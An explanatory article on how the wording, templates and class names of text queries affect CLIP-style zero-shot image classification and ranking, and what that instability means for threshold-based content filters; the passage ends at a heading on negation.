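# How the wording and length of text queries change CLIP's image classification, and what this means for content filters

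## How CLIP classifies an image from written labels

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a neural network OpenAI released in January 2021, scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Anyone can use it to build an image classifier by writing a phrase for each label. For example, given a photograph and the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", CLIP scores each phrase against the photograph, and the phrase with the higher score is the answer. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled training images for the task. The same method can produce a content filter, which flags, hides or removes images that seem to break a rule. Someone describes the forbidden content in a few words, and the filter flags every image that matches the description closely enough.

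The phrases do the job that labelled examples do in an ordinary classifier, so rewording a phrase, lengthening it or changing the phrases it competes with can change the result for the same image. Most papers call such a phrase a prompt, but "query" is clearer because CLIP compares the text with an image rather than following it as an instruction. A typical query puts a class name, such as "boxer", into a template of fixed words, such as "a photo of a ...". Some queries also describe what the thing looks like.

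Models of this design are still heavily used. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), which presents Google DeepMind's successor to CLIP, describes contrastive image-text models as the mainstream approach to understanding the content of images. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model of this type feeds dozens of production systems at Pinterest. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the vision component of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a language model that also takes images, started from a copy of SigLIP 2.

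### Two encoders and 400 million captions

Before CLIP, an image classifier usually had a fixed list of categories, and its makers had to collect labelled photographs for each one. ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1,000 categories and 1.28 million labelled training images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-made labels with text that already accompanied pictures on the web. They searched public sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, mostly common words and phrases from the English Wikipedia. They took up to 20,000 pairs for each term and collected 400 million in total.

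CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict an image's caption word by word. It learned slowly, because the text beside a picture may be a description, a comment or something only loosely related, and its exact wording is very hard to predict. A simpler network that predicted which words occur, regardless of order, learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times faster. The developers then trained the network only to match each image with its whole text. This made learning another four times more efficient, and it became CLIP's training task.

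CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder turns an image's pixels into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an embedding of the same length as the image's. It takes its output from a single position, the marker that ends the text, so one embedding represents the whole query, whether the query is one word or three sentences.

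OpenAI trained both encoders together on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. The training program compared every image in a batch with every text in it, which makes about 1.07 billion combinations, and only 32,768 of these are real pairs. Training adjusted the encoders so that the embeddings of real pairs moved closer together and those of mismatched pairs moved apart. It scored the model both on finding the right text for each image in the batch and on finding the right image for each text.

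CLIP learns the embedding of a word like "dog" from the images and other words that accompany it in the training data, without being given a definition. The training captions are mostly sentences and seldom single words, which is one reason putting a class name into a template usually raises accuracy somewhat.

### From similarity to a percentage

CLIP's similarity score is the cosine of the angle between an image embedding and a text embedding. To compute it, the program scales both embeddings to length one, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. In principle the score can range from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

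Real scores occupy a small part of that range. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) measured scores for images generated from written descriptions of accidents. Across 22,200 mismatched image-text pairs, the mean score was 0.178, with a standard deviation of 0.044. Matched pairs had a mean of 0.243 and a standard deviation of 0.040. These means correspond to angles of about 80 degrees for mismatched pairs and 76 degrees for matched pairs. Even unrelated pairs score well above zero, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space. The scores of matched and mismatched pairs also overlap heavily. Typical scores vary with the data, and *Modest-Align* (2025) found that the scores of image-text pairs in four datasets clustered around 0.3.

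CLIP divides every score by a number called the temperature, which magnifies these small differences enough to produce confident percentages. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature during training, starting from 0.07, and capped the resulting multiplier at 100 because larger factors made training unstable. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) notes that the temperature settled at 0.01, which is the same as multiplying the scores by 100. The public code for OpenAI's *CLIP* returns scores that already include this factor.

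A formula with the name softmax then turns the magnified scores into shares that add up to 100%. For an image embedding *v* and text embeddings *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, one for each of the *K* labels, the share of label *i* is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

where τ is the temperature and exp(*x*) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

A photograph might score 0.27 with the label "a photo of a wolf" and 0.25 with "a photo of a husky". These scores are invented, but they lie in the range that real pairs produce. CLIP multiplies them by 100, which makes the difference 2, so the wolf label gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the share of the husky label, or about 88% against 12%. If someone rewords the husky label and its score rises to 0.28, the difference becomes 1 in the husky's favour. The wolf label's share then falls to about 27%, even though its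 score hasn't changed, and the husky label's share rises to about 73%.

Without the factor of 100, the original scores would have given probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%. With it, each 0.01 increase in a label's similarity score multiplies that label's odds by about 2.7. The rewording in the example moved one score by 0.03, less than one standard deviation of the scores among the mismatched accident pairs, and this changed the odds by a factor of 20.

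CLIP's percentages add up to 100% across the labels on the list, whatever those labels are. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, an image compared with "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" gets 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. A photograph of a teapot would also get three percentages that add up to 100%, although none of those labels describes it. A high percentage therefore means that a label fits the image better than the others on the list, and it can change when the list does.

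### The words as the weights of a classifier

The last step of an ordinary image classifier is usually linear. The network turns the image into a list of numbers, and the classifier has another list, called weights, for each category. For each category, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It then picks the category with the largest total. Training uses labelled examples to adjust the weights so that the classifier picks the correct category as often as possible.

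CLIP multiplies and adds as a linear classifier does, but uses the text embedding of each label as the weights. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another. Typing ten labels specifies a ten-way linear classifier, and rewording one of them replaces a tenth of the classifier's weights.

With two labels, CLIP assigns an image with embedding *v* to label A when *v*·*a* is greater than *v*·*b*, or equivalently when *v*·(*a* − *b*) is greater than zero. The boundary between the labels is a flat surface perpendicular to *a* − *b*, the difference between the two text embeddings. Rewording B changes *b*, which tilts the surface. Images far from the surface keep their label, but those near it may switch in either direction, so a wording that corrects one mistake can introduce another.

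CLIP can classify images without labelled examples of the classes because its training resembles that task. Radford and colleagues point out that each training batch amounts to a made-up classification problem, with 32,768 classes defined in words and one example of each. A user who writes labels gives the model a similar problem. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, equal to the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled images. Averaged over 20 datasets, it did as well as a linear classifier trained on the same image embeddings with four labelled examples per class.

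One advantage of labelled examples is that they correct bad weights. If a conventional classifier keeps confusing two categories, further training moves their weights apart. Weights that come from a phrase stay the same until somebody notices the problem and writes a different phrase. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* that CLIP got every test image wrong in ten ImageNet categories, although its accuracy across all thousand categories was 64.1%. Each of those images scored higher with some wrong label than with the right one.

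Much of the method's appeal is that classifying many images takes little computation. The text encoder processes each label only once, and the system stores the resulting embeddings for reuse. Each new image then needs only one pass through the image encoder and a few multiplications, which suits anyone who has to sort millions of images.

### Two ways to decide

A system needs a rule to turn CLIP's scores into a decision. In the wolf and husky example, the system compares all the labels on a list and returns the one with the highest score. It returns a label even when nothing on the list fits, unless the designer has added a label for "none of these". The softmax doesn't change the order of the labels, so a system that only needs the highest-scoring label can skip it.

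Flagging images above a threshold needs only one text query. The designer sets a score, such as 0.26, and the system flags every image that exceeds it. Builders of large training datasets also use this kind of cut-off. According to *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), the makers of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, discarded every pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3. Beal and colleagues did the same at Pinterest with a threshold they tuned. A content filter instead acts on the images that score high.

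The two rules respond differently to wording. Suppose a new template raises the score of every label by 0.03. The differences between labels stay the same, so the best label and all the percentages do too. But under a threshold of 0.26, an image that scored 0.25 now scores 0.28, and the filter flags it. CLIP's training gives a designer little help in choosing the threshold, because its objective depends only on the differences between scores in a batch. Tschannen and colleagues trained SigLIP 2, like its predecessor SigLIP, to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair, which is closer to what a threshold does.

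OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, which describes the model's intended uses, lists every deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope, citing how much CLIP's performance varies with the choice of categories. The page that hosts the card shows 6.4 million downloads of one version of the model in a single month.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can flag a harmless image or miss one that breaks the rule, and a single accuracy figure combines both errors. Four measures separate them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the filter flags. Recall is the share of rule-breaking images that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that break the rule, which is what a person reviewing the flags will notice. The base rate is the share of all images that break the rule, and it depends on what people upload, not on the filter.

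The accident images can serve as an example if we treat the matched pairs as images that break a rule, treat the mismatched pairs as harmless ones, and assume that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. A threshold of 0.25 then gives a recall of about 43% and a false positive rate of about 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.21 raises recall to about 80% and the false positive rate to about 23%. A real filter would probably separate its images better, because each mismatched pair combines one accident with the description of another, and the two often have much in common.

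Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of images that break the rule. With its threshold at 0.25, the filter would be correct in about 89% of its flags on a test collection where half the images break the rule. On a website where one image in a thousand does, the same filter at the same threshold would catch 43 of the 100 violating images in every 100,000, but it would also flag about 5,100 of the 99,900 others. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

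## How templates and class names change accuracy

A filter's scores, and therefore its mistakes, depend on the query's wording. Most measurements of this effect come from benchmarks that record how often CLIP picks the correct label from a list. Both the class name and the template around it can change.

### Why a bare class name does poorly

The people who built most image datasets didn't expect the class names to matter. According to Radford and colleagues, the typical dataset labels each image with a number and includes a separate file that maps the numbers to English names, often chosen somewhat haphazardly. Poorly chosen names don't harm a conventional classifier, which learns each class from the images and would work equally well with gibberish names. But CLIP computes its classifier's weights from the names. Two datasets, one of flowers and one of German traffic signs, seemed to come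 with no names, which prevents zero-shot classification until someone writes them.

Radford and colleagues gave ambiguity as one of two reasons why a bare class name often does badly. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine. If both queries are just "crane", the text encoder produces the same embedding for both, and the two classes tie on every image. In a dataset of pet photographs, "boxer" clearly means a breed of dog to anyone who sees the other class names. The text encoder processes each query separately, so the word could just as well mean an athlete.

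The other reason is that single-word captions were rare in CLIP's training data. The template "A photo of a {label}." makes the query look more like a caption and indicates that the text is about the content of an image. It raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. It doesn't help with "crane", since "a photo of a crane" is just as ambiguous.

### Templates for a particular task

A more specific template can also reduce ambiguity. For the pet photographs, Radford and colleagues used "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet.", which makes "boxer" much more likely to mean the dog than the athlete. Naming the category also helped with dishes ("a type of food") and with aircraft models, many of which have names that mean little on their own. For satellite images they used variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}.", because a forest seen from above looks little like the forests in ordinary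 photographs. When the task was to read a word or number in the picture, putting quotation marks around it in the query improved the results, probably because caption writers put quotation marks around text that is visible in the image.

*DEFTS* (Zeng, 2026), a study of classification with few labelled images, still used "a centered satellite photo of {c}" and "a photo of {c}, a type of food" as standard queries, where {c} is the class name. *Beyond Templates* (2026) tested many models on satellite and aerial images and found that templates written for that domain were a strong baseline and that descriptions from a language model lowered accuracy in most cases.

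Testing whether a wording helps requires labelled images. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP's answers with the correct labels on their benchmarks and kept the wordings that did well. Their accuracy figures are zero-shot in the sense that no labelled image changed CLIP's parameters, but they still include some fitting because the researchers used labels to choose the text. Someone who writes a query for a new task without labelled images to test it should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

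### Averaging over many templates

Instead of looking for one best template, a user can combine many. Radford and colleagues did this for most of their datasets, with templates that differed in small ways, for example in whether they called the object big or small. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) gives the procedure as a formula. For each class, the program

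1. inserts the class name into every template,
2. runs each resulting text through the text encoder and scales each embedding to length one,
3. averages the embeddings entry by entry, and
4. scales the average back to length one.

With *n* templates whose embeddings for one class are *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the weights *w* for that class are

$$w = \frac{m}{\lVert m \rVert}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i$$

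where ‖*m*‖ is the length of the average. The score of an image embedding *v* is then

$$v \cdot w = \frac{1}{\lVert m \rVert} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v \cdot t_i$$

When the text embeddings of several templates are averaged, the resulting score is the average of the templates' separate scores divided by the length of the averaged embedding. That length is below one unless all the templates produce the same embedding. Suppose two templates score 0.24 and 0.28 on an image, and the cosine between their embeddings is 0.9. The average score is 0.26, the averaged embedding has a length of about 0.975, and the final score is about 0.267. Dividing by the length raises scores a little, so a threshold chosen for single templates no longer means quite the same thing after a switch to averaging.

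Averaging a class's text embeddings over many templates helps because each template brings in its own associations. For example, "origami crane" is a more common phrase than "origami vault", so the word "origami" shifts the two embeddings differently for reasons unrelated to the image. Over many templates, these shifts partly cancel, and the average is closer to the meaning of the class name.

Averaging the text embeddings from many templates adds no computation when the classifier is running. For ImageNet, 80 templates and 1,000 classes make 80,000 texts, which the text encoder processes once. The program then stores 1,000 averaged embeddings and compares each new image with them, the same number as with a single template. Radford and colleagues averaged embeddings for this reason. Averaging probabilities would have required storing all 80,000 embeddings and comparing every image with each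 of them.

On ImageNet, averaging over 80 templates raised accuracy by 3.5 points over the single template "A photo of a {label}.", for a total gain of almost 5 points over bare class names. The average gain over 36 datasets was also almost 5 points, which Radford and colleagues compared to the gain from using four times as much computing power on a model that gets bare names.

Not every model of this type gains as much from combining templates. *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026) found only modest differences between a single template and two ways of combining ten on a model for ultrasound images. In *MedP-CLIP* (2026), which covers several kinds of medical image, the choice of template mattered considerably. Some single templates beat averaging on particular datasets, but none did so reliably, and averaging gave steadier results. *CARPRT* (2026) weights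 the templates separately for each class, since the wording that suits one class may not suit another.

### How far apart templates are on a recent model

Newer models have overtaken those behind the 2021 figures. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, repeated the experiment with SigLIP 2 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They tested the bare class name, seven standard templates one at a time, and the average of the seven. They also reported the difference in accuracy between SigLIP 2 and a large model from OpenCLIP, an open-source family of CLIP models. The last column here is calculated from those differences.

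| Query | SigLIP 2 accuracy (%) | OpenCLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| class name only | 83.38 | 83.04 |
| itap of a {class name} | 84.53 | 83.95 |
| a bad photo of the {class name} | 83.97 | 83.27 |
| a photo of the large {class name} | 82.32 | 83.16 |
| a photo of the small {class name} | 81.75 | 83.15 |
| art of the {class name} | 81.35 | 81.16 |
| a {class name} in a video game | 80.01 | 82.72 |
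| a origami {class name} | 79.94 | 80.36 |
| average of the seven templates | 85.03 | 84.54 |

("Itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture".)

For SigLIP 2, the best and worst single templates differ by 4.6 points in accuracy, or about 2,300 of the 50,000 images. The four newer models that Volkov and colleagues tested, released between 2023 and 2025, differ from each other by less, all scoring between 83.0% and 85.0% with averaged templates.

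Five of the seven templates did worse than the class name alone on SigLIP 2, compared with three on OpenCLIP. The template "in a video game" lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on SigLIP 2 but only 0.3 on OpenCLIP. A template that works well on one model may work poorly on another, so keeping old queries after upgrading a model could reduce accuracy.

The average beat every individual template on both models, although most of the templates in it were weak. Its lead over the bare name was 1.7 points on SigLIP 2, compared with almost 5 points on ImageNet in 2021. The two figures come from different models and different numbers of templates, but they suggest that newer models lose less accuracy when given only a bare name. Volkov and colleagues also tried keeping all 8,000 embeddings (eight queries for each of 1,000 classes) and classifying each image by the embeddings nearest to it. The best version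 reached 84.4%, so averaging was more accurate and took less computation.

Choosing the best query for each class would give CLIP 89.96% accuracy, and choosing the best one for each image would give 91.96%. These are upper limits that nobody could reach in practice, because choosing the best query requires knowing the correct answers. The choice for each class also depends on only 50 images, some of them mislabelled. For the class "polecat", for example, the origami template scored 84% and the next best 52%, though ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that class are correctly labelled. A template that does so well there is mostly matching the labelling errors, and anyone who tunes queries on a flawed test set can unknowingly choose queries that do the same.

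Accuracy varies much more on specialised datasets. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) tested a variant of CLIP that arranges its embeddings in a curved space. The model's average accuracy over three datasets, of food, birds and flowers, was 3.26% with the official template and 42.11% with an ordinary photo template. The paper singled out these datasets because results on them were unstable, so this is an extreme case. Still, a researcher who tried only the official template would have concluded that the model had learned almost nothing about the three subjects. Models that answer in words are also sensitive to phrasing. In *MYOPIA* (2026), ten phrasings of one instruction gave results up to 41.5 points apart on traffic signs.

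Templates also affect how often a system accepts images that belong to none of its classes, an error much closer to a filter's false alarm. *OT-DETECTOR* (2025) measured this with a threshold that accepted 95% of the images that did belong. On average across four collections of outside images, the system accepted 23.9% with "A tattoo of a [CLASS]." and 26.6% with "A bad photo of the [CLASS]." The tattoo template did better on three collections but worse on pictures of textures, where it accepted 47.6%, against 42.6% for the other. Adding "cropped" to the paper's best template made the outside images more similar to the queries and the results noticeably worse.

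### Choosing the class name

A good template can't make up for a bad class name. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, and OpenAI later rewrote many of the names for use with CLIP. For example, *COOkeD* (2025) points out that OpenAI's list changes "vault" to "vaulted or arched ceiling", which rules out a bank vault. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, SigLIP 2 scored 81.1% with bare WordNet names and 83.5% with bare OpenAI names. That 2.4-point gain is about twice what the best single template added. A further revision of OpenAI's names made almost no difference.

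Some names are precise but rare in the captions that CLIP learned from. The iNaturalist dataset labels animals, plants and fungi with their scientific names, such as *Cristidiscoidea*, and *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP is only 3% accurate with them. Replacing each name with visual words, selected using a few images per class, raised accuracy only to 7.25%. Common names for the same species accompany far more of CLIP's training images, and they work better. *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) compared two methods for deciding whether an image belongs to one named class. One scored 50.0 with common names and 45.6 with scientific names, and the other scored 60.3 and 54.4.

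Vague class names cause a different problem, because people rarely use them in captions. The CIFAR20 dataset, for example, has a class called "large man-made outdoor things", which covers bridges, roads, castles and skyscrapers. *CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) replaces each broad class with a list of the specific things it contains. CLIP compares the image with all the specific names, and the program multiplies each name's probability by the probability of its broad class. It then returns the broad class of the name with the highest product.

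The dataset's own list of specific classes raised accuracy on CIFAR20 from 59.6% to 85.3%, but that list was unusually good because it named exactly what the images showed. With lists predicted by the language model GPT-3, accuracy reached 65.0%. On most of the other datasets GPT-3's lists added less than two points, and on two they added nothing. Someone who writes a filter for a broad category such as "dangerous objects" also has to predict its contents, because no complete list of what people will upload exists.

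A clear, common name can also fail because it overlaps with another on the list. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, words that people now use for the same thing. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that an OpenCLIP model labelled 35.8% of the laptop training images as laptops and 44.6% as notebooks. The model put 57.2% of the "tiger cat" images under "tabby", 23.8% under "tiger" and only 6.9% under "tiger cat". Some of the "tiger" answers were right, because the class contains many photographs of actual tigers. Rewording can't separate classes whose definitions overlap, so it would make more sense to merge them or accept either answer.

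The class name provides most of the information in a query. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) removed the names and kept only descriptions of what things look like, and accuracy fell sharply.

### What a better template changes inside the model

Zeng found evidence that the text embeddings already carry the information about how the classes differ, and that a better template helps by moving each embedding to a better position rather than by adding information.

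If a classifier has ten classes, its ten text embeddings span a subspace of at most ten dimensions within the 768-dimensional space that this version of CLIP uses. Any image embedding *v* is the sum of a part in that subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has a dot product of zero with every text embedding, so it has no effect on any score. The choice of classes therefore determines which features of an image can affect the scores.

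Zeng tested whether the text space leaves out too much of the information needed to tell classes apart. For each class, a program took 80% of the labelled images, kept only the part of their embeddings within the text space, and averaged them. It then assigned each remaining image to the class with the nearest average. This was much more accurate than ordinary zero-shot classification, although both methods used the same dimensions. The space contained enough information, but the text embeddings were in a different part of it from the image embeddings. This is partly because of the known separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings, which means the images of a class don't gather around the embedding of its name.

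Zeng then tested zero-shot classification and the method based on image averages on 12 datasets, using three kinds of query: the class name alone, "a photo of a {class}", and templates written by hand for each dataset. Zero-shot accuracy rose with each improvement in the wording, while the accuracy of the other method hardly changed. So the class names alone already supply the useful dimensions, and a better template mainly moves each text embedding to a better position within them. ImageNet can't be used to test this, because the embeddings of its 1,000 class names span all 768 dimensions.

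This also suggests why rewording the query reaches a limit. Even with the hand-written templates, zero-shot accuracy averaged 74.7% over the 12 datasets. Zeng's method, which combines text embeddings with labelled images, reached 77.1% with one image per class and 84.6% with sixteen. A labelled image gives direct evidence of where a class lies in the embedding space, while a user who only rewords the query has to guess.

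With enough labelled images, the wording may stop mattering. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) applied CLIP to an optical fibre that senses vibrations. The researchers turned its signals into coloured charts and asked CLIP to tell apart six conditions, such as digging, walking and no event. They compared four sets of queries:

| Queries for each class | Accuracy (%) |
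|---|---|
| three simple phrases | 96.82 |
| phrases specific to fibre sensing, plus a descriptive paragraph | 96.81 |
| phrases that also list what the event is not | 96.74 |
| phrases written to separate shaking from similar events | 96.74 |

The whole spread in accuracy is 0.08 points. Changing which labelled images the system received moved accuracy more, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. But the system had 128 labelled images per class. It stored their embeddings, adjusted them through training, and scored each class for a new image using the stored images most similar to it. It added these scores to the text scores, and according to the researchers, the image scores determined the decision.

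Without the labelled images, CLIP scored 16.67% on the same task, the same as guessing among six classes, because it put nearly every image into one class. The researchers published this zero-shot result for only one of the four sets of queries, the one with descriptive paragraphs. The experiment therefore can't show how much wording matters when text scores alone determine the result, as in a filter that consists of a typed phrase and a threshold.

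## How small rewordings reorder the results

Image search is a closer comparison than accuracy benchmarks for a filter that consists of one phrase and a threshold. Benchmarks record only which label scores highest for each image, whereas a search engine built on CLIP, like the filter, ranks a whole collection against one query. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured how much small edits to the query change that ranking.

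### 190 queries and a million video frames

The 190 queries came from the 2016 to 2022 rounds of TRECVID, a long-running evaluation of video search. Each one describes a place, an object, an action or a combination of these. The images were about a million still frames from web video, one per shot. For each query, a program ranked all the frames by similarity score, edited the query, ranked the frames again and compared the two lists.

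The edits fell into three classes:

- Surface edits change the letter case or the punctuation, or introduce typing errors.
- Syntactic edits cut the query down to its keywords or nouns, sometimes in shuffled order, much as people do in a search box.
- Meaning-preserving edits replace words with synonyms or paraphrase the whole query.

Tran and Rossetto tested seven models of CLIP's design, none of them from OpenAI. Four are standard models trained on the public LAION datasets. A fifth, also trained on LAION data, encodes text with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. The sixth, FARE2-H14, had extra training on text with altered characters. The last, EVA02-L14, encodes text with Meta's large language model Llama 3.

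### Instability and brittleness

The study has two measures. Instability is how far the ranking changes. To compute it, the program compares the first result of both lists, then the first two, the first three and so on, and takes a weighted average of the agreement:

$$\text{Instability} = 1 - (1-p)\sum_{k} p^{\,k-1} A_k$$

Here *A*ₖ is the number of images that appear in the first *k* results of both lists, divided by the number of different images in the two lists together. The constant *p* is 0.99, which gives the first ten depths about 10% of the weight and the first hundred about 63%. An instability of 0 means identical rankings, and 1 means that the lists have nothing in common. (The formula as printed in the paper also divides each term by *k*. Two identical lists would then have an instability of about 0.95, so the published results can't come from that version.)

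Brittleness relates this change to how far the edit moved the query's embedding:

$$\text{Brittleness} = \log\left(\frac{\text{instability} \times D}{d}\right)$$

The distance *d* is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the edited query. *D*, the average distance between different original queries, puts models with tightly and loosely packed embeddings on the same scale.

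As an invented example, suppose *D* is 0.5. Adding a full stop moves the embedding by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2, while a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 and causes an instability of 0.7. The paraphrase reorders the results far more, but the full stop has the higher brittleness, 2.3 against 0.6, because its effect is large for such a small movement. The measure tends to give tiny edits higher scores because instability can't exceed 1, which limits the brittleness of edits that move the embedding a long way.

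### Which edits changed the rankings

A regression over all models and edits put the baseline instability at 0.568. The regression adjusts this value up or down for each model and class of edit, so the baseline isn't quite a plain average. If agreement were the same at every depth, the result lists for the original and edited queries would share about 60 of their first 100 images at this baseline.

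Synonyms and paraphrases lowered the overlap most, although they were meant to keep the meaning. Cutting a query down to keywords or nouns also lowered it considerably. Shuffling the remaining words lowered it less than removing the others, which suggests the models depend much more on which words are present than on their order.

Surface edits left most of the ranking in place, but even a full stop at the end of a query changed the results. The text encoder treats the full stop as a token, which contributes to the single embedding that represents the query. OpenAI's standard template, "A photo of a {label}.", ends with a full stop, so leaving it out changes the query slightly. Surface edits had the largest effect of the three classes relative to how little they moved the embedding.

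The paper is less clear about letter case. Its overlap analysis shows that most of the models convert text to a single case, so capitals and small letters give identical rankings, but its abstract and discussion list case among the edits to which the models overreact. Both can be true if the overreaction comes from the few models that distinguish capitals. These are probably the two with separate language models as text encoders, and Tran and Rossetto did find the multilingual one remarkably brittle for its fairly low instability. For the other models, case probably makes no difference, but punctuation does.

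Instability measures how much a ranking differs from the one for the original query, not whether it is worse. The study didn't check which frames match the query, so an edited query could have found better images. It also didn't measure classification accuracy, which can stay the same while a ranking changes a lot. A ranking doesn't show whether all the scores rose or fell together, which would change the number of images above a threshold. Tran and Rossetto warn that brittleness could make content moderation inconsistent or unsafe, but they didn't test a filter.

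*PRSM* (2025) supports the general pattern with queries about people. When only the opening words of a query changed, about 89 of the top 100 results stayed the same. Rankings were much less stable when a language model rewrote the query. If a filter flagged the top 100 images, even changing the opening words would replace about 11 of them.

### Models that are steadier

EVA02-L14 and FARE2-H14 had the lowest brittleness of the seven models and the highest overlap after surface edits. EVA02-L14, which uses Llama 3 as its text encoder, also performed best on paraphrases, although its rankings still changed. But it did consistently poorly when queries were reduced to keywords or nouns. Using a language model as the text encoder therefore helps with reworded sentences but may not help with queries of two or three keywords.

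FARE2-H14 was trained with a method from *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which made the text encoder more robust to single-character changes. Tran and Rossetto point out that the symbols and digits inserted in that training are unlike what users type. Even so, the model was steadier on ordinary typing errors, though paraphrases still affected it.

Training on paraphrases is a more direct remedy. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (2024) presents a model trained this way, called ParaCLIP. It handled the change from "a remote control" to "a controller for a television that is wirelessly operated" better than OpenAI's CLIP did. It also retrieved the same set of images for two queries that differed only by the word "was", while CLIP retrieved different sets. For one of those two queries, though, ParaCLIP found slightly fewer of the right images than CLIP.

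### Why word order counts for little

CLIP's training rarely rewards attention to grammar. The other captions in a training batch usually describe entirely different things, so the model can match "a dog on the grass" with its photograph by detecting a dog and some grass. According to *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025), batches rarely include captions that share the same words but differ in meaning, and only such captions would penalise a model for ignoring word order.

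The usual test for this pairs an image of an orange square and a blue triangle with two captions, a correct one and "an orange triangle and a blue square". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) confirms earlier findings that CLIP treats the concepts as an unordered collection when it compares text with images. Its title indicates that this is not true of each encoder by itself.

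This explains why shuffling the words has a mild effect, but not why adding a full stop changes the results. A model that only collected concepts would give the same results with or without punctuation, so something else must make the rankings sensitive to edits that add no concept.

Small rewordings probably reorder the results partly because many scores are close together. Suppose the scores of a million frames followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.044, the same as for the mismatched accident images. The 100th and 200th highest scores would then be about 0.008 apart. A rewording that raised the 200th frame's score by that much, relative to the others, would move it up a hundred places.

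### The gap between image and text embeddings

Tran and Rossetto also point to the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Training should in principle place an image and its caption at the same point, but the embeddings occupy separate regions. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) credits Liang and colleagues with first identifying the gap in 2022. They suggested that the encoders initially place their embeddings in two narrow cones, and that training preserves the separation. Others attribute the gap to the training objective, the temperature, too little training, or captions that contain less information than their images.

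In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how training preserves the gap between images and captions. The training loss is close to zero once each image is nearer to its own caption than to any other, even if all the images lie on one side and all the captions on the other. Under certain conditions, training first flattens each group along the direction of the gap and then lines up the two groups in the remaining directions, after which nothing pulls them together.

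The gap matters because it magnifies the effect of rewording. Choosing the label with the highest similarity is the same as choosing the one at the shortest distance. If a rewording shifts a text embedding *t* by a small amount ε, its squared distance from an image embedding *v* becomes

$$\lVert v-(t+\varepsilon)\rVert^2 = \lVert v-t\rVert^2 - 2\,(v-t)\cdot\varepsilon + \lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

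The middle term can grow with the distance between image and text, so the same rewording can have more effect on images farther from the text. In CLIP, all images are far from the text. Even a typical matching pair, with a score of 0.24, is about 1.23 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (opposite). In one example from Chowers and colleagues, CLIP labels a picture as a dog with the template "a photo of a" and as a frog with "photograph of the".

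One remedy moves all the text embeddings towards the images, in a direction perpendicular to the differences between the texts. This changes every squared distance from an image by the same amount, so the nearest label stays the same. Because the texts are now closer to the images, random shifts in their embeddings change fewer answers. In experiments with such random noise, the answers changed much less often, with no loss of accuracy. The proof doesn't cover real rephrasings, because they mostly move embeddings within the region that texts already occupy. Even so, accuracy under rephrasing rose on a set of questions about images.

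The direction of the move seems to matter. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that two earlier studies that tried to narrow the gap after training reported that doing so could make results worse.

The gap between images and texts can explain why rewording flips an image from one label to another, but it is a weaker explanation of the reordered video frames. When one query ranks many images, a shift of ε in the query embedding changes the difference between the scores of images *v*₁ and *v*₂ by (*v*₁ − *v*₂)·ε. The offset that separates all images from all texts is the same for both images, so it cancels out. Tran and Rossetto didn't test whether the gap explains the reordering.

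### Negation

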